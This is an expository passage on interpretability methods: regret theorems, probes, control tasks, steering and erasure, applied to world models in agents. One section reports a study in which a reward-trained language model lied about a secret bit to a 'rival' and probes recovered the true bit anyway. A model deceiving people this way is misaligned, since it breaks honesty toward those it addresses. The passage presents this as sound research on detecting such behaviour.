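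The remedy is to let the agent choose between betting on the event and taking a lottery ticket with known odds. If the ticket has a 1% chance of winning, the agent should bet on the pedestrian on the riskier street and take the ticket on the other. The wrong choice gives up 95% of the best chance of winning on the riskier street and 90% on the other, so an agent that represents both streets identically has an average regret of at least 0.45.

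An evaluator who offers K tickets with evenly spaced odds can estimate the event's probability from how often the agent prefers the event to the ticket. The estimate's mean squared error is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4K²). With ten tickets and an average regret of 0.01, this bound is 0.0225, which corresponds to a typical error of at most 0.15.

### Recovering a model of the world from choices

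Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that a sufficiently capable agent's choices reveal the transition probabilities of its whole environment, which are the chances that action a in state s leads to state s′.

The method gives the agent a series of either-or goals. Each requires it to take action a in state s a hundred times, say, and its opening move commits it to one of two results: s′ follows at most k times, or more than k times. A competent agent commits to "more than k" when k is low and to "at most k" when k is high. If it switches at around 30, the transition probability is about 0.3. For an agent with regret at most δ on goals of up to n successive steps, the error in the recovered probability P is at most

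$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With a regret of 0.1, goals of 101 steps and a true probability of 0.5, the error is at most 0.075. If an action leads to a collision with probability 0.9 in one state and 0.1 in another, errors this small can't make the two states look alike, so the agent must distinguish them. But for a rare event with a true probability of 0.001, the bound is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still stay within the theorem's bound.

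Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from the choices of an agent that is optimal only for next-step goals. The theorem for longer goals assumes that the agent observes the full state, never randomises and keeps its regret below the limit on every goal the method uses. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the trained agents broke the last assumption, failing some goals completely. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and it improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

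Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that randomise and see only part of the state. For agents that randomise, the theorem requires a regret below ½, because an agent that knows nothing can reach ½ by tossing a coin between two options, which always achieves at least half the success of the better one.

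### Agents that must work out which environment they are in

In the theorem by Richens and colleagues there is one environment. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider an agent that may be in any of several environments and has to infer which from its own experience. Suppose two environments share a state that every near-optimal policy passes through with probability at least ρ, and that the good actions there are completely different in the two. Let g be the gap in value between good and bad actions, γ the discount applied to rewards at each step, T the latest step at which the agent reaches the shared state, and ε the agent's shortfall from the best possible return. The distributions of the agent's memory in the two environments must then differ by a total variation distance of at least

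$$1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{\rho\,\gamma^{T}g}$$

The distance is at least 0.72 if ρ is 0.8, the discount by step T is 0.9, the gap is 1 and the shortfall is 0.1.

In the ForkWorld experiment, a corridor leads to a fork with one arm up and one down. The agent knows which end it has to reach, but the "up" and "down" controls are swapped in half the episodes, and it can't find out in the corridor whether they are. A policy that always presses the same button at the fork for a given goal can succeed in at most half the episodes. Networks that remembered their last few moves, or carried a memory from step to step, succeeded in 75 to 88%. For agents that don't randomise, that score alone proves that they treat normal and swapped controls differently.

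The agents' activations are consistent with their scores. On the first visit to the fork, a simple classifier reading the activations identified the version of the controls in 48% of cases, no better than chance, because the agents had not yet observed anything that distinguished the versions. After an agent had tried an arm and come back, the classifier was correct in 97 to 100% of cases for networks with memory and 50% for the network without memory.

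The four theorems demand different things of the agent:

| Theorem | What the agent observes | How well it must perform | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | The full state | Limited regret on every goal used, without randomising | Its choices reveal the transition probabilities |
| Cifuentes | Part of the state | Limited regret on every goal used, below ½ if it randomises | Its choices reveal an approximate model |
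| Nayebi | Part of the state | Low average regret on bets | Its memory separates situations that call for opposite bets |
| Yamin and colleagues | The state, but not which environment it is in | Near-optimal for every goal in every environment | Its memory separates environments that call for different actions |

Nayebi's version is the easiest to apply, because a real agent will fail at some tasks and an evaluator can measure an average. It still requires an agent that can take on arbitrary bets. A language model can do that, but most driving policies can't without retraining.

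### Why a poor score proves little

High regret doesn't show that a distinction is missing. An agent may encode the pedestrian and still bet yes every time, in which case its regret is 0.444, the same as that of an agent that merges the frames. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can also know how its environment works but plan badly.

For example, one of the networks with memory in ForkWorld received the version of the controls as an input but succeeded in only 78% of episodes, even though a small decoder could predict from its activations, without error, where each move at the fork would lead. The network without memory succeeded in 19% of episodes, while always pressing the same button would have given 50%, so the missing variable can't fully explain its score either. Yamin and colleagues attribute the rest of the shortfall to contradictory training signals at the fork, which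 left the network lingering there or going back into the corridor.

Low regret doesn't show whether an agent represents distinctions that the tasks don't test. Nayebi says this of all such theorems, and Cifuentes notes that even an optimal agent need not know about transitions that its observations never reveal. A network trained on a single task can therefore do that task very well while merging situations that a different task would require it to separate.

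### Seeing how a network extrapolates

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) look for such merged situations by giving a trained network small new tasks. The researcher first names the variables that ought to matter, such as the position of every piece on a board, then fine-tunes the network on a few examples whose answers depend only on those variables and sees how it extrapolates to new inputs. A network that already organises its inputs by the board should give the same answer to two move sequences that lead to the same board. Vafa and colleagues call this an inductive bias probe, after the term for a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others.

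In their main experiment, they trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions on new systems were almost perfect, with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force on the planets of our own solar system, using the true force at 1% of the positions. It predicted the force poorly at the remaining positions.

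To find out what rule the network was following, they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in about 9,000 other systems and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. They gave the same examples to a simple nearest-neighbour rule that used the true masses, positions and velocities, and the search then found Newton's law in all five samples. This shows that the examples were sufficient for a learner that organised them by the right variables.

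### Boards with the same legal moves

The other experiments used the board game Othello and a "lattice", a line of up to five positions along which a marker moves left or right or stays put. Networks learned to continue sequences of legal moves in each, and their top prediction was legal more than 99% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then gave every board, or every position on the line, a random label of 0 or 1 and fine-tuned the networks on 100 labelled sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. They scored each network on how consistently it gives the same answer to sequences that lead to the same state, and on how consistently it separates sequences that lead to different states. For both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

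| Network | Lattice: same state | Lattice: different states | Othello: same board | Othello: different boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba-2, no earlier training | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Mamba-2, trained on moves | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

In Othello, learning the game made both networks worse at separating different boards. The likely reason is that many different boards allow the same legal moves, and a network that only has to produce a legal move can treat them alike. The trained transformer scored 0.46 on pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 on pairs with different legal moves. All five types of network in the study showed this gap, both in Othello and on the lattice. A network fine-tuned to draw the whole board often drew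 a wrong board that had exactly the right set of legal moves.

The theorems on regret would allow an agent trained to predict legal moves to merge two boards that have the same legal moves. Both boards call for the same prediction, so merging them doesn't hurt performance on the training task. But the difference between them could matter as much for playing well as the difference between a living and a dead group of stones does in Go.

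Despite these scores, the networks may still have held information about the board. Vafa and colleagues also trained them to predict which colour had more pieces, which depends on the board and not only on the legal moves. The transformer that had already learned the game was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. Although its score for separating boards had fallen, it had learned something about the board that helped with the new task.

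### Objections to reading a gap from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the network, so the test may destroy what it is meant to measure. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the orbit experiment and tried to read the force from the network's activations without altering the network. On unfamiliar systems, a linear readout from the activations had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a readout from the raw inputs. The network's own force predictions had a correlation of 0.05 after full fine-tuning and 0.65 after updating just the last layer.

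They conclude that fine-tuning erased information about the planet's speed and its distance from the star, because all the fine-tuning examples had a star of the same mass and the network could fit them with cruder rules. The evidence for complete erasure is weak, since the strongest correlations with speed and distance fell by only about 0.15 in the neurons that changed most. The explanation also fits only part of the original study. Every planet in our solar system orbits the same star, but the 9,000 systems used for the five nonsensical formulas had stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses. Still, the readout shows that information about the force was available in the original network, so the failure to extrapolate doesn't prove that the network never encoded it.

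Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had learned to simulate a supernova badly. A single linear readout from the unaltered activations had a correlation of at most about 0.2 with the energy of the gas, but full fine-tuning raised this to 0.71. They conclude that the network learned the variable during the test. But more flexible readouts of the same unaltered activations reached 0.48 and 0.64, so either those readouts learned part of the variable themselves or the activations already contained some of the information. Comparing the result with that of an untrained network, as Vafa and colleagues did for the games, helps detect learning during the test.

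The encoding of the orbit data may have caused some of the trouble. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin an arbitrary code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the released network in *From Kepler to Newton* and found that the best linear map from these codes to true positions had an R² of 0.86. A circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud of points. A network can't calculate distances without accurate positions, so it can't calculate the force either.

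Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions they could use. With the last 100, the activations contained the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less precisely (about 0.9). With only the last two, the force reached 0.999 and the ellipse about 0.9. The networks with the longer history also predicted orbits more accurately. The simulations in both studies leave out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit is an exact ellipse, and a network that represents the ellipse can extend the orbit without calculating any force. The force is therefore redundant for predicting these orbits, and it becomes decision-relevant only when the task changes, for example if a second star passes by.

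Vafa and colleagues also ran a small version of the test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's path with ten of the force values filled in and had to predict the rest, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, and the formulas that fitted them were not Newton's law. The models' training texts cover gravity extensively, so the models had probably learned the law but failed to connect it to these numbers.

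## Reading a variable from activations with probes

A probe is a small model trained to predict a variable from a network's activations. Training a probe does not change the network, whereas fine-tuning the network to find out what it represents can change the representation, as the planetary-orbit experiments showed.

### Training and testing a probe

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a driving policy encodes pedestrians. The evaluator runs the policy on several thousand frames, records the activations at one layer, and labels each frame by whether a pedestrian is present. The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

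$$\hat p(\text{pedestrian}\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

Here h is the list of activations, w holds the weights, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w and b. The evaluator then checks the predictions on frames from drives not used in training. A nonlinear probe has one or more hidden layers between the activations and the prediction. In a language model, the evaluator also has to choose which token's activations to use, because the model computes separate activations for each token.

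Accuracy is a poor measure of a probe for a rare variable. If pedestrians are in 10% of frames, a probe that always predicts "no pedestrian" is 90% accurate. Evaluators therefore balance the test set or use the AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a random frame with a pedestrian a higher score than a random frame without one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the variable in a form that this kind of probe can extract. If a probe fails, the variable may still be present, because any extraction method gives a lower bound on what a network has encoded, as Hewitt points out in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*.

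### Controls for a positive result

A powerful probe can learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by training probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They then assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same probes to predict those tags. The random tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag.

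| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on a real task, such as tagging parts of speech, minus its accuracy on a control task that it can learn only by memorising random labels. The large nonlinear probe is no better than the linear one at tagging parts of speech but much better at memorising, so its 97.3% tagging accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo represents.

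*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for random tags just memorises them, which makes the random-label control unlike any real language task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces the control with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels and the probe together, so a more complex probe adds bits to the total. Random labels are still used as a control, often in a stricter form. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes activations from a model's written reasoning to predict whether copying them into another run will produce the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. Shuffling labels only among activations at the same position controls for this,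 and probes with real labels still beat those with shuffled labels by 0.26 to 0.28 AUROC on average.

A probe may also succeed because the variable can be predicted from the raw input. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained simple classifiers on the text that language models had received and compared them with published probes. Earlier researchers had predicted the coordinates of places worldwide from Llama-2's activations, with an R² of up to 0.91. The spelling of the names alone gave 0.61, so most of the difference probably came from the model. For places within New York City, spelling gave 0.33 and the best probe 0.36, so the probe's result is not evidence that the model contains a map of the city. Other probes had identified a chatbot user's age, gender, education and social status with 94 to 98% accuracy, but word and letter counts gave 92 to 98%. Models playing users with those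 attributes had generated the conversations, and their wording revealed the attributes.

Even an untrained network's activations retain much of the information in its input. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) probed a network trained on the board game Othello for the contents of each square. Always guessing "empty" gives an error rate of 47%. A nonlinear probe had an error rate of about 26% on a network with random weights and 1.7% on the trained network, so only the drop from 26% to 1.7% is evidence of learning.

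The last control is to test the probe on data where features that were correlated in training no longer are. Garg found that a classifier using word counts could label statements comparing two numbers as true or false with 97 to 99% accuracy, so a probe that does well on them may be relying on the wording. On Spanish–English translations, that classifier's accuracy fell to 49%, while published probes trained on the same number comparisons reached 97%. For the driving policy, the equivalent is to train the probe on pedestrians at crossings and test it on pedestrians elsewhere. For a robot policy, the probe needs testing on the policy's own attempts as well as the expert's, because it can work on one and fail on the other, as with the count of button presses in the password task. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) uses the term "weak decodability" for success on data like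 the training data, because a probe can achieve it by reading a correlated feature.

### Conditional probing

Comparing a probe on the activations with a probe on a baseline can hide information that only the activations contain. Conditional probing, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) introduced, measures how far the prediction loss drops when the activations are added to the baseline:

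$$I(R\to V\mid B)=L(B)-L(B,R)$$

L(B) is the lowest average loss a probe of the chosen kind can reach when it predicts the variable V from the baseline B. L(B, R) is the lowest average loss it can reach when it predicts V from both B and the representation R. The loss on each case is −log₂ of the probability the probe gave to the true value of V, so both quantities are in bits.

Suppose that in one town, 10% of frames contain a pedestrian, 10% contain a crossing, and 8% contain both, so 2% contain a pedestrian but no crossing. A network has an activation that is 1 in those 2% of frames and 0 in all others. The baseline is whether a crossing is in view.

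| What the probe receives | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.469 bits |
| Crossing | 0.211 bits |
| Activation | 0.400 bits |
| Crossing and activation | 0.072 bits |

Adding the activation to the baseline reduces the probe's loss from 0.211 to 0.072 bits. This conditional gain of 0.139 bits is about two thirds of the uncertainty about the pedestrian that remains once the crossing is known. The activation identifies exactly the pedestrians that a crossing detector would miss. An evaluator who compared separate probes might conclude that the network adds nothing, because the activation alone does 0.189 bits worse than the baseline. These losses measure errors in predicting the pedestrian, not harm to the policy's return.

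Hewitt and colleagues found a milder case of this in real language models. Part-of-speech information seemed to fade in RoBERTa's later layers, but the fading disappeared once they added the word itself as a baseline. The later layers had therefore lost only the part-of-speech information that the word itself reveals, and had kept the information that depends on context.

A low score, conditional or not, may also mean that the input contains little information about the variable. Garg therefore places each score between a floor, which is what a simple baseline can predict, and a ceiling, which is the best possible prediction from the full input:

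$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{\text{probe}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

In one test, small networks had to combine the results of simulated studies, which required estimating how much the studies truly differed from one another. When Garg made the data noisier, the probe's R² for this hidden quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.34. The highest R² achievable from the data also fell, from 0.76 to 0.40, so the network recovered 84% of the available information before the change and 85% after. The probe's R² fell because the variable had become harder to observe, while the network encoded it as well as before.

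### A false negative in Othello

A network rarely discards a visible variable completely, because two images that differ by a pedestrian will nearly always produce slightly different activations. Hewitt gives the extreme case of a box that assigns every input a unique number, which preserves all the information without making any of it easier to use. A probe therefore tests whether a model of limited capacity can extract the variable. A policy's decisions depend on what the rest of its own network can extract, and a probe may approximate that poorly.

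The best-known example is a network trained on Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white pieces and a move turns over any opposing pieces it traps in a line. Li and colleagues trained the eight-layer network on 20 million random legal games, giving it only the lists of moves. Its preferred next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. Linear probes for whether each square was black, white or empty had error rates of at least 20%, not much better than on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes succeeded, and Li and colleagues concluded that any representation of the board did not have a simple linear form.

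*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) changed the labels to indicate whether each piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, theirs, empty | 99.6% |

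Nonlinear probes recover a piece's colour better than linear probes because colour depends on the product of two variables. Let m be +1 for a piece that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's piece, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A piece is black when m × t = 1. A linear probe can only compare a weighted sum of m and t with a cut-off, and no choice of weights gets all four combinations right. A nonlinear probe can multiply them. Encoding whose piece it is, rather than its colour, suits the network's task because a move is legal if it traps the opponent's pieces, whatever their colour.

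Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network uses the new directions by adding them to its activations to change the owner of a piece. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.72 to 0.10. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the work to seven families of language model and also concluded that such networks learn the board. The networks in the fine-tuning tests by Vafa and colleagues may therefore have represented the board in a form that a probe could read, despite their low scores.

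The usual controls would not have exposed the mistake. Garg built a baseline that records who placed each piece but ignores all flips. Adding the network's activations to this baseline changed a linear probe's accuracy by −0.1 points with black and white labels and by +18 points with "mine" and "theirs" labels. Conditional probing therefore gives the same false negative if the labels use the wrong coordinates. An evaluator of a driving policy might make the same mistake by looking for a pedestrian's position on a map when the network encodes it relative to the car. It is sensible to try the coordinates in which the right action is easiest to compute.

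### Other reasons a probe fails

Sometimes the labels are right but the probe is too simple. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured how well linear and nonlinear readouts could recover five kinds of fact from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. Nonlinear readouts scored above 0.7 on all five, and linear readouts scored 0.

A probe's accuracy also depends on the layer it reads. In the Othello network, a linear probe could tell whether a square was empty with 76.8% accuracy just before the first attention step and 98.9% just after it. Information can also appear later than an evaluator expects. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game the network often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable. The choice of token matters too, since a model may gather information about a sentence at its full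 stop and hold little of it at the word the evaluator probes.

Even the right kind of probe can fail if it is trained on too few examples. Garg's nonlinear probe for black and white pieces reached 89.2% on the same Othello network where Nanda and colleagues report 98.7%. Garg had about 4,700 training positions per square and says the earlier work used more. Fitting can go wrong in other ways too. In some of the networks studied in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), the output layer read the activations better than a fitted linear probe did, although the output layer was a linear map that the probe could have learned.

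Showing that a variable is present and showing that it is missing call for different probes. Hewitt and Liang recommend small hidden layers and, for some tasks, few training examples. These restrictions make it harder for a probe to memorise the task, so its success is better evidence that the activations encode the variable. But they can also make a probe miss a variable that is encoded. An evaluator who wants to claim that a variable is missing should therefore use a more powerful probe and as much training data as possible.

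#### Training labels that always agree

A probe can also learn the wrong variable when two variables coincide in its training data. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) gave language models a secret bit, 0 or 1, and asked them to tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. After reward training, a version of Gemma-2-9B lied to the rival in every test. A probe trained to read the bit from conversations with the ally had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with the rival. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000.

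With an ally, the true bit always matches the answer to give, so the training labels fit either one. With a rival they are opposites, so a score of 0.006 means that the probe ranked the cases almost perfectly in reverse. The bit was clearly still in the activations, because the score would have been about 0.5 if it had vanished. The prompt stated the bit, though, so the probe may have read a stored copy of it. The better probe also had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not explain the whole improvement.

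Jayabahu also shows that retraining a probe for each condition can make a variable appear lost. The test used one unchanged model, Llama-3.1-8B, with 14 system prompts. On the rival's conversations, probes retrained for each prompt had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a probe trained once and applied to all 14 prompts stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one prompt, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the shared probe scored 0.986 on the same conversations, although both had been perfect on held-out conversations with the ally. An evaluator comparing two versions of a policy could easily mistake such a drop for evidence that training had erased the variable.

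#### Encoding by absence

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say in *What is Missing?* that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. The neuron needs only a negative connection from whatever detects the concept and a positive connection from something else. For example, a "clear road" neuron could receive a positive signal from road surface and a negative one from pedestrians.

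To see whether image classifiers work this way, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most activated each neuron in a network's final layer. They then pasted the small patch that activated the neuron least into a corner of each image. In VGG19, an older image network, average activation fell from 2.98 to 0.94, while a random patch lowered it to 2.68. In ResNet-50, it fell from 0.18 to 0.03, while a random patch lowered it to 0.16. The suppressing patches often showed a similar class, so a neuron for one breed of dog responded to that breed's features and to the absence of another's.

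If a network represents a pedestrian only through low activity in a "clear road" neuron, methods that look for a neuron that activates when a pedestrian appears will find nothing. A linear probe can in principle detect the pedestrian, because a negative weight makes low activity count as evidence for the concept. But a probe can also fail if it reads activations after the network has set negative values to zero, as many networks do. The "clear road" neuron would then be zero both when a pedestrian is in the road and when the car faces a wall, so the probe would need other neurons to distinguish the two. Nanda and colleagues found a similar arrangement in the Othello network, where the direction for "empty" is nearly the reverse of the signal that a move has been played on the square (an average cosine similarity of −0.862, where −1 is exactly opposite).

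A model can learn to rely on the absence of a feature, and a correction that only addresses the feature's presence can leave that fault in place. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on images of skin lesions in which every benign case had a coloured patch beside it. A standard correction stopped the classifier from treating the patch as a sign of a benign lesion, and its accuracy on images without patches looked good. But it still treated the lack of a patch as a sign of malignancy. When malignant lesions had the patch instead, it identified only 17% of them. Correcting for absence as well raised this to 43%.

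### Steering where every decoder fails

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, expected that steering a model's answers would fail wherever decoders could not find the answer in its activations. Nadaf tested six language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's first letter. To steer a model, Nadaf recorded its activations on prompts with 15 worked examples and on prompts with none, and took the average difference. Adding this difference to the activations on a new prompt often made the model do the task without examples.

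Nadaf then used three decoders to look for the right answer in the activations without steering. The first applied the model's output layer to earlier layers, the second did the same after a correction fitted to each layer, and the third was a nonlinear probe with a random-label control. A decoder counted as successful if it ranked the right answer among its top ten often enough.

| Result | Combinations of task and model (of 72) |
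|---|---|
| The model's output layer finds the answer | 61 |
| Only the corrected output layer finds it | 1 |
| Only the nonlinear probe finds it | 5 |
| No decoder finds it | 5 |

Steering succeeded in all five cases where every decoder failed, with accuracies between 46% and 90%. The cases that only the nonlinear probe solved show how badly a search can miss a variable that is present. For first letters in one version of Gemma-2-9B, applying the output layer to the activations recovered the answer at most 8.1% of the time at any layer, while the nonlinear probe recovered it 91.2% of the time at layer 38 of 42. For capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, the nonlinear probe was most accurate at layer 2.

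The five remaining cases are weaker evidence of hidden information than they seem, because the steering signal came from prompts with worked examples and so specified the task. Nadaf interprets the signal as an instruction that later layers carry out. If so, the decoders may have failed to find the answer because it wasn't in the unsteered activations. The cases do show that a decoder's failure doesn't indicate what a network can compute when prompted differently.

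Three of the five cases also involve the colours of objects, where the decoder test could hardly have succeeded. There are so few common colours that a probe can put the right one in its top ten without using the input. The nonlinear probes scored 82 to 88% on colours, and the random-label controls scored 88 to 99%. The control rightly stopped Nadaf from counting colours as a success on all six models, but because it scored so close to 100%, a probe that found a real signal could not have scored clearly higher. Each task also had fewer than 100 words, with a fifth reserved for testing, which is very little data for a probe with millions of weights.

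### What a credible negative needs

The colour task shows why a failed probe is weak evidence that a variable is missing until the evaluator has shown that the test could have succeeded. The most direct way to show this is with a positive control, a variable that the network is known to encode and that is about as hard to find. If the missing variable might be pedestrians, cyclists would be a good control, provided the policy brakes for them. They should be about as large in the image and as rare in the data as pedestrians, and the evaluator should use the same layers, kinds of probe and number of examples for both. An easier control, such as the colour of the sky, would not show that the test can find pedestrians.

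Another option is to plant a signal of known strength and check whether the probe detects it. *Excess Separability* (2026) did this for a probe that tests whether a benchmark leaked into a model's training data. On the paper's scale, the test detected effects of size 1.5 about 80% of the time and had little power below 1. The paper concludes that a null result must be reported with this detection limit.

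#### The smallest effect the test could detect

The noise in the test set also sets a limit. With the usual 5% rate of false alarms, the smallest effect that a test detects 80% of the time is, in the formula that *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) uses for an experiment on software downloads,

$$\text{smallest detectable effect}\approx(1.96+0.84)\times\text{standard error}$$

Suppose the evaluator tests the pedestrian probe on 400 frames, half of them with a pedestrian. If the probe performs at chance, the standard error of its accuracy is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025, so the smallest detectable effect is 0.07. A result near 50% then makes a true accuracy of 57% or more unlikely, but 53% remains quite possible. Detecting 52% would take about 4,900 frames, half of them with a pedestrian. If pedestrians appear in only 0.1% of frames, collecting those 2,450 pedestrian frames requires recording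 about 2.5 million frames.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises choosing the smallest effect that would change the decision. In the driving example, the car should brake unless the chance of a pedestrian is below 1%. If 10% of frames contain pedestrians and a reading of the activations is equally reliable on frames with and without them, a "clear" reading lowers the chance below 1% only if the reading is right more than 91.7% of the time. An accuracy of 57% is too low to change the car's decision, and the test with 400 frames is sensitive enough to detect an accuracy that would.

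The calculation changes if the probe's reliability varies between frames. A probe that is always correct in 14% of frames and correct half the time in the rest also has an accuracy of 57%. If the car could identify the reliable frames, it could drive on when they were clear and reduce its average loss by 0.14 × 0.9 = 0.126. The evaluator should therefore check the probe's most confident predictions as well as its average accuracy.

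A hundred frames from one drive contain much less information than a hundred frames from different drives, so counting frames can overstate how much data a probe has. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a null result with a smallest detectable effect of 0.335 standard deviations, based on 195 measurements. Those measurements came from only 75 prompts, so the true smallest detectable effect was larger, and the paper claims only that it found no difference.

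A detection limit and a positive control guard against different errors. The detection-limit formula accounts for chance variation in the test set, but not for the possibility that the probe never learned the variable. A positive control can succeed even when there is too little data to answer the main question. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of physiological recordings, found no effect in individual people, although its positive controls worked at that level. A calculation then showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect.

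#### Several probes and a behavioural test

A single probe can fail for many reasons, so the evaluator should try linear and nonlinear probes at several layers and tokens, with more than one way of expressing the variable. The comparison should also include the network's own output layer where it applies. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) tested two nonlinear probes, a two-layer network and a small transformer, after a linear probe on the image model DINOv3 did badly on the most intense cases in the paper's data. Both also did badly on those cases, so the failure was not just a limit of linear probes.

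In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) report a careful negative result. They used probes on two sizes of Qwen3 to look for the step at which the model's mathematical reasoning goes wrong beyond recovery. They set in advance how much a probe had to improve on the best method that doesn't use activations, kept training and test problems separate, and compared the probes with a rule that guesses a late step from the length of the reasoning. On the smaller model, a probe trained to find this step failed to beat the rule in any of 10 runs, but an average of five such probes beat it in one of two training set-ups. The researchers limit their conclusion to the probes, layers and labels they tested.

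The same study shows why that restraint is necessary. One probe, trained to predict whether the final answer was right, tended to score reasoning with a fatal step higher than reasoning that another attempt could have rescued (AUROC 0.76). A probe trained differently on the same activations tended to do the opposite (0.40). The location of the fatal step may also be partly unobserved, because it is defined by how the rest of the reasoning turns out, which activations at an earlier step need not determine.

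A behavioural test can check a probe's result without depending on the choice of probe. If the evaluator adds a pedestrian to an otherwise identical scene and the car brakes, the information reached the brake, and a probe that found nothing at any layer missed it. Good performance on a pair of situations that call for opposite actions likewise shows that the information distinguishing them reached the output. If the car doesn't respond when it should, and well-controlled probes of several kinds find nothing, the two results together are evidence that the network doesn't encode the pedestrian in a usable form. The behavioural failure alone isn't enough, because the network might encode the pedestrian without using that information.

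## Variables that are encoded but not used

A driving policy can encode pedestrians but never brake for them, and a probe can't detect this fault because it reads only the activations. Networks encode a lot of information that has no effect on their output. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models whether an image contained an object such as a blue sphere. Linear probes on the activations identified the object's material and size, and the number and colours of the other objects, with near-perfect accuracy, though the question was about none of these. The models' scores for "yes" and "no" mainly contained information that could change the answer, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the image.

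To find out whether a policy uses a variable, an evaluator has to change the activations and watch the action.

### Erasing the variable

Amnesic probing removes a variable from the activations and runs the rest of the network on what remains. If a linear probe reads the variable along a direction v of length 1, the edited activations are

$$h'=h-(v\cdot h)\,v$$

A new probe can often still detect the variable along another direction, so the evaluator repeats the step until linear probes fail. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only one step. It changes the activations as little as possible while making their average the same for every value of the variable, so no linear probe can do better than always guessing the same value.

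Suppose an evaluator erases the information about whether a pedestrian is present from the driving policy's activations. If the car then brakes equally often with and without a pedestrian, but still steers normally and stops at red lights, the policy was using that variable. A worse driving score alone wouldn't show this, because a crude edit can break the network. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) set single layers of several robot policies to zero, and one policy, X-VLA, failed every task whichever layer they chose.

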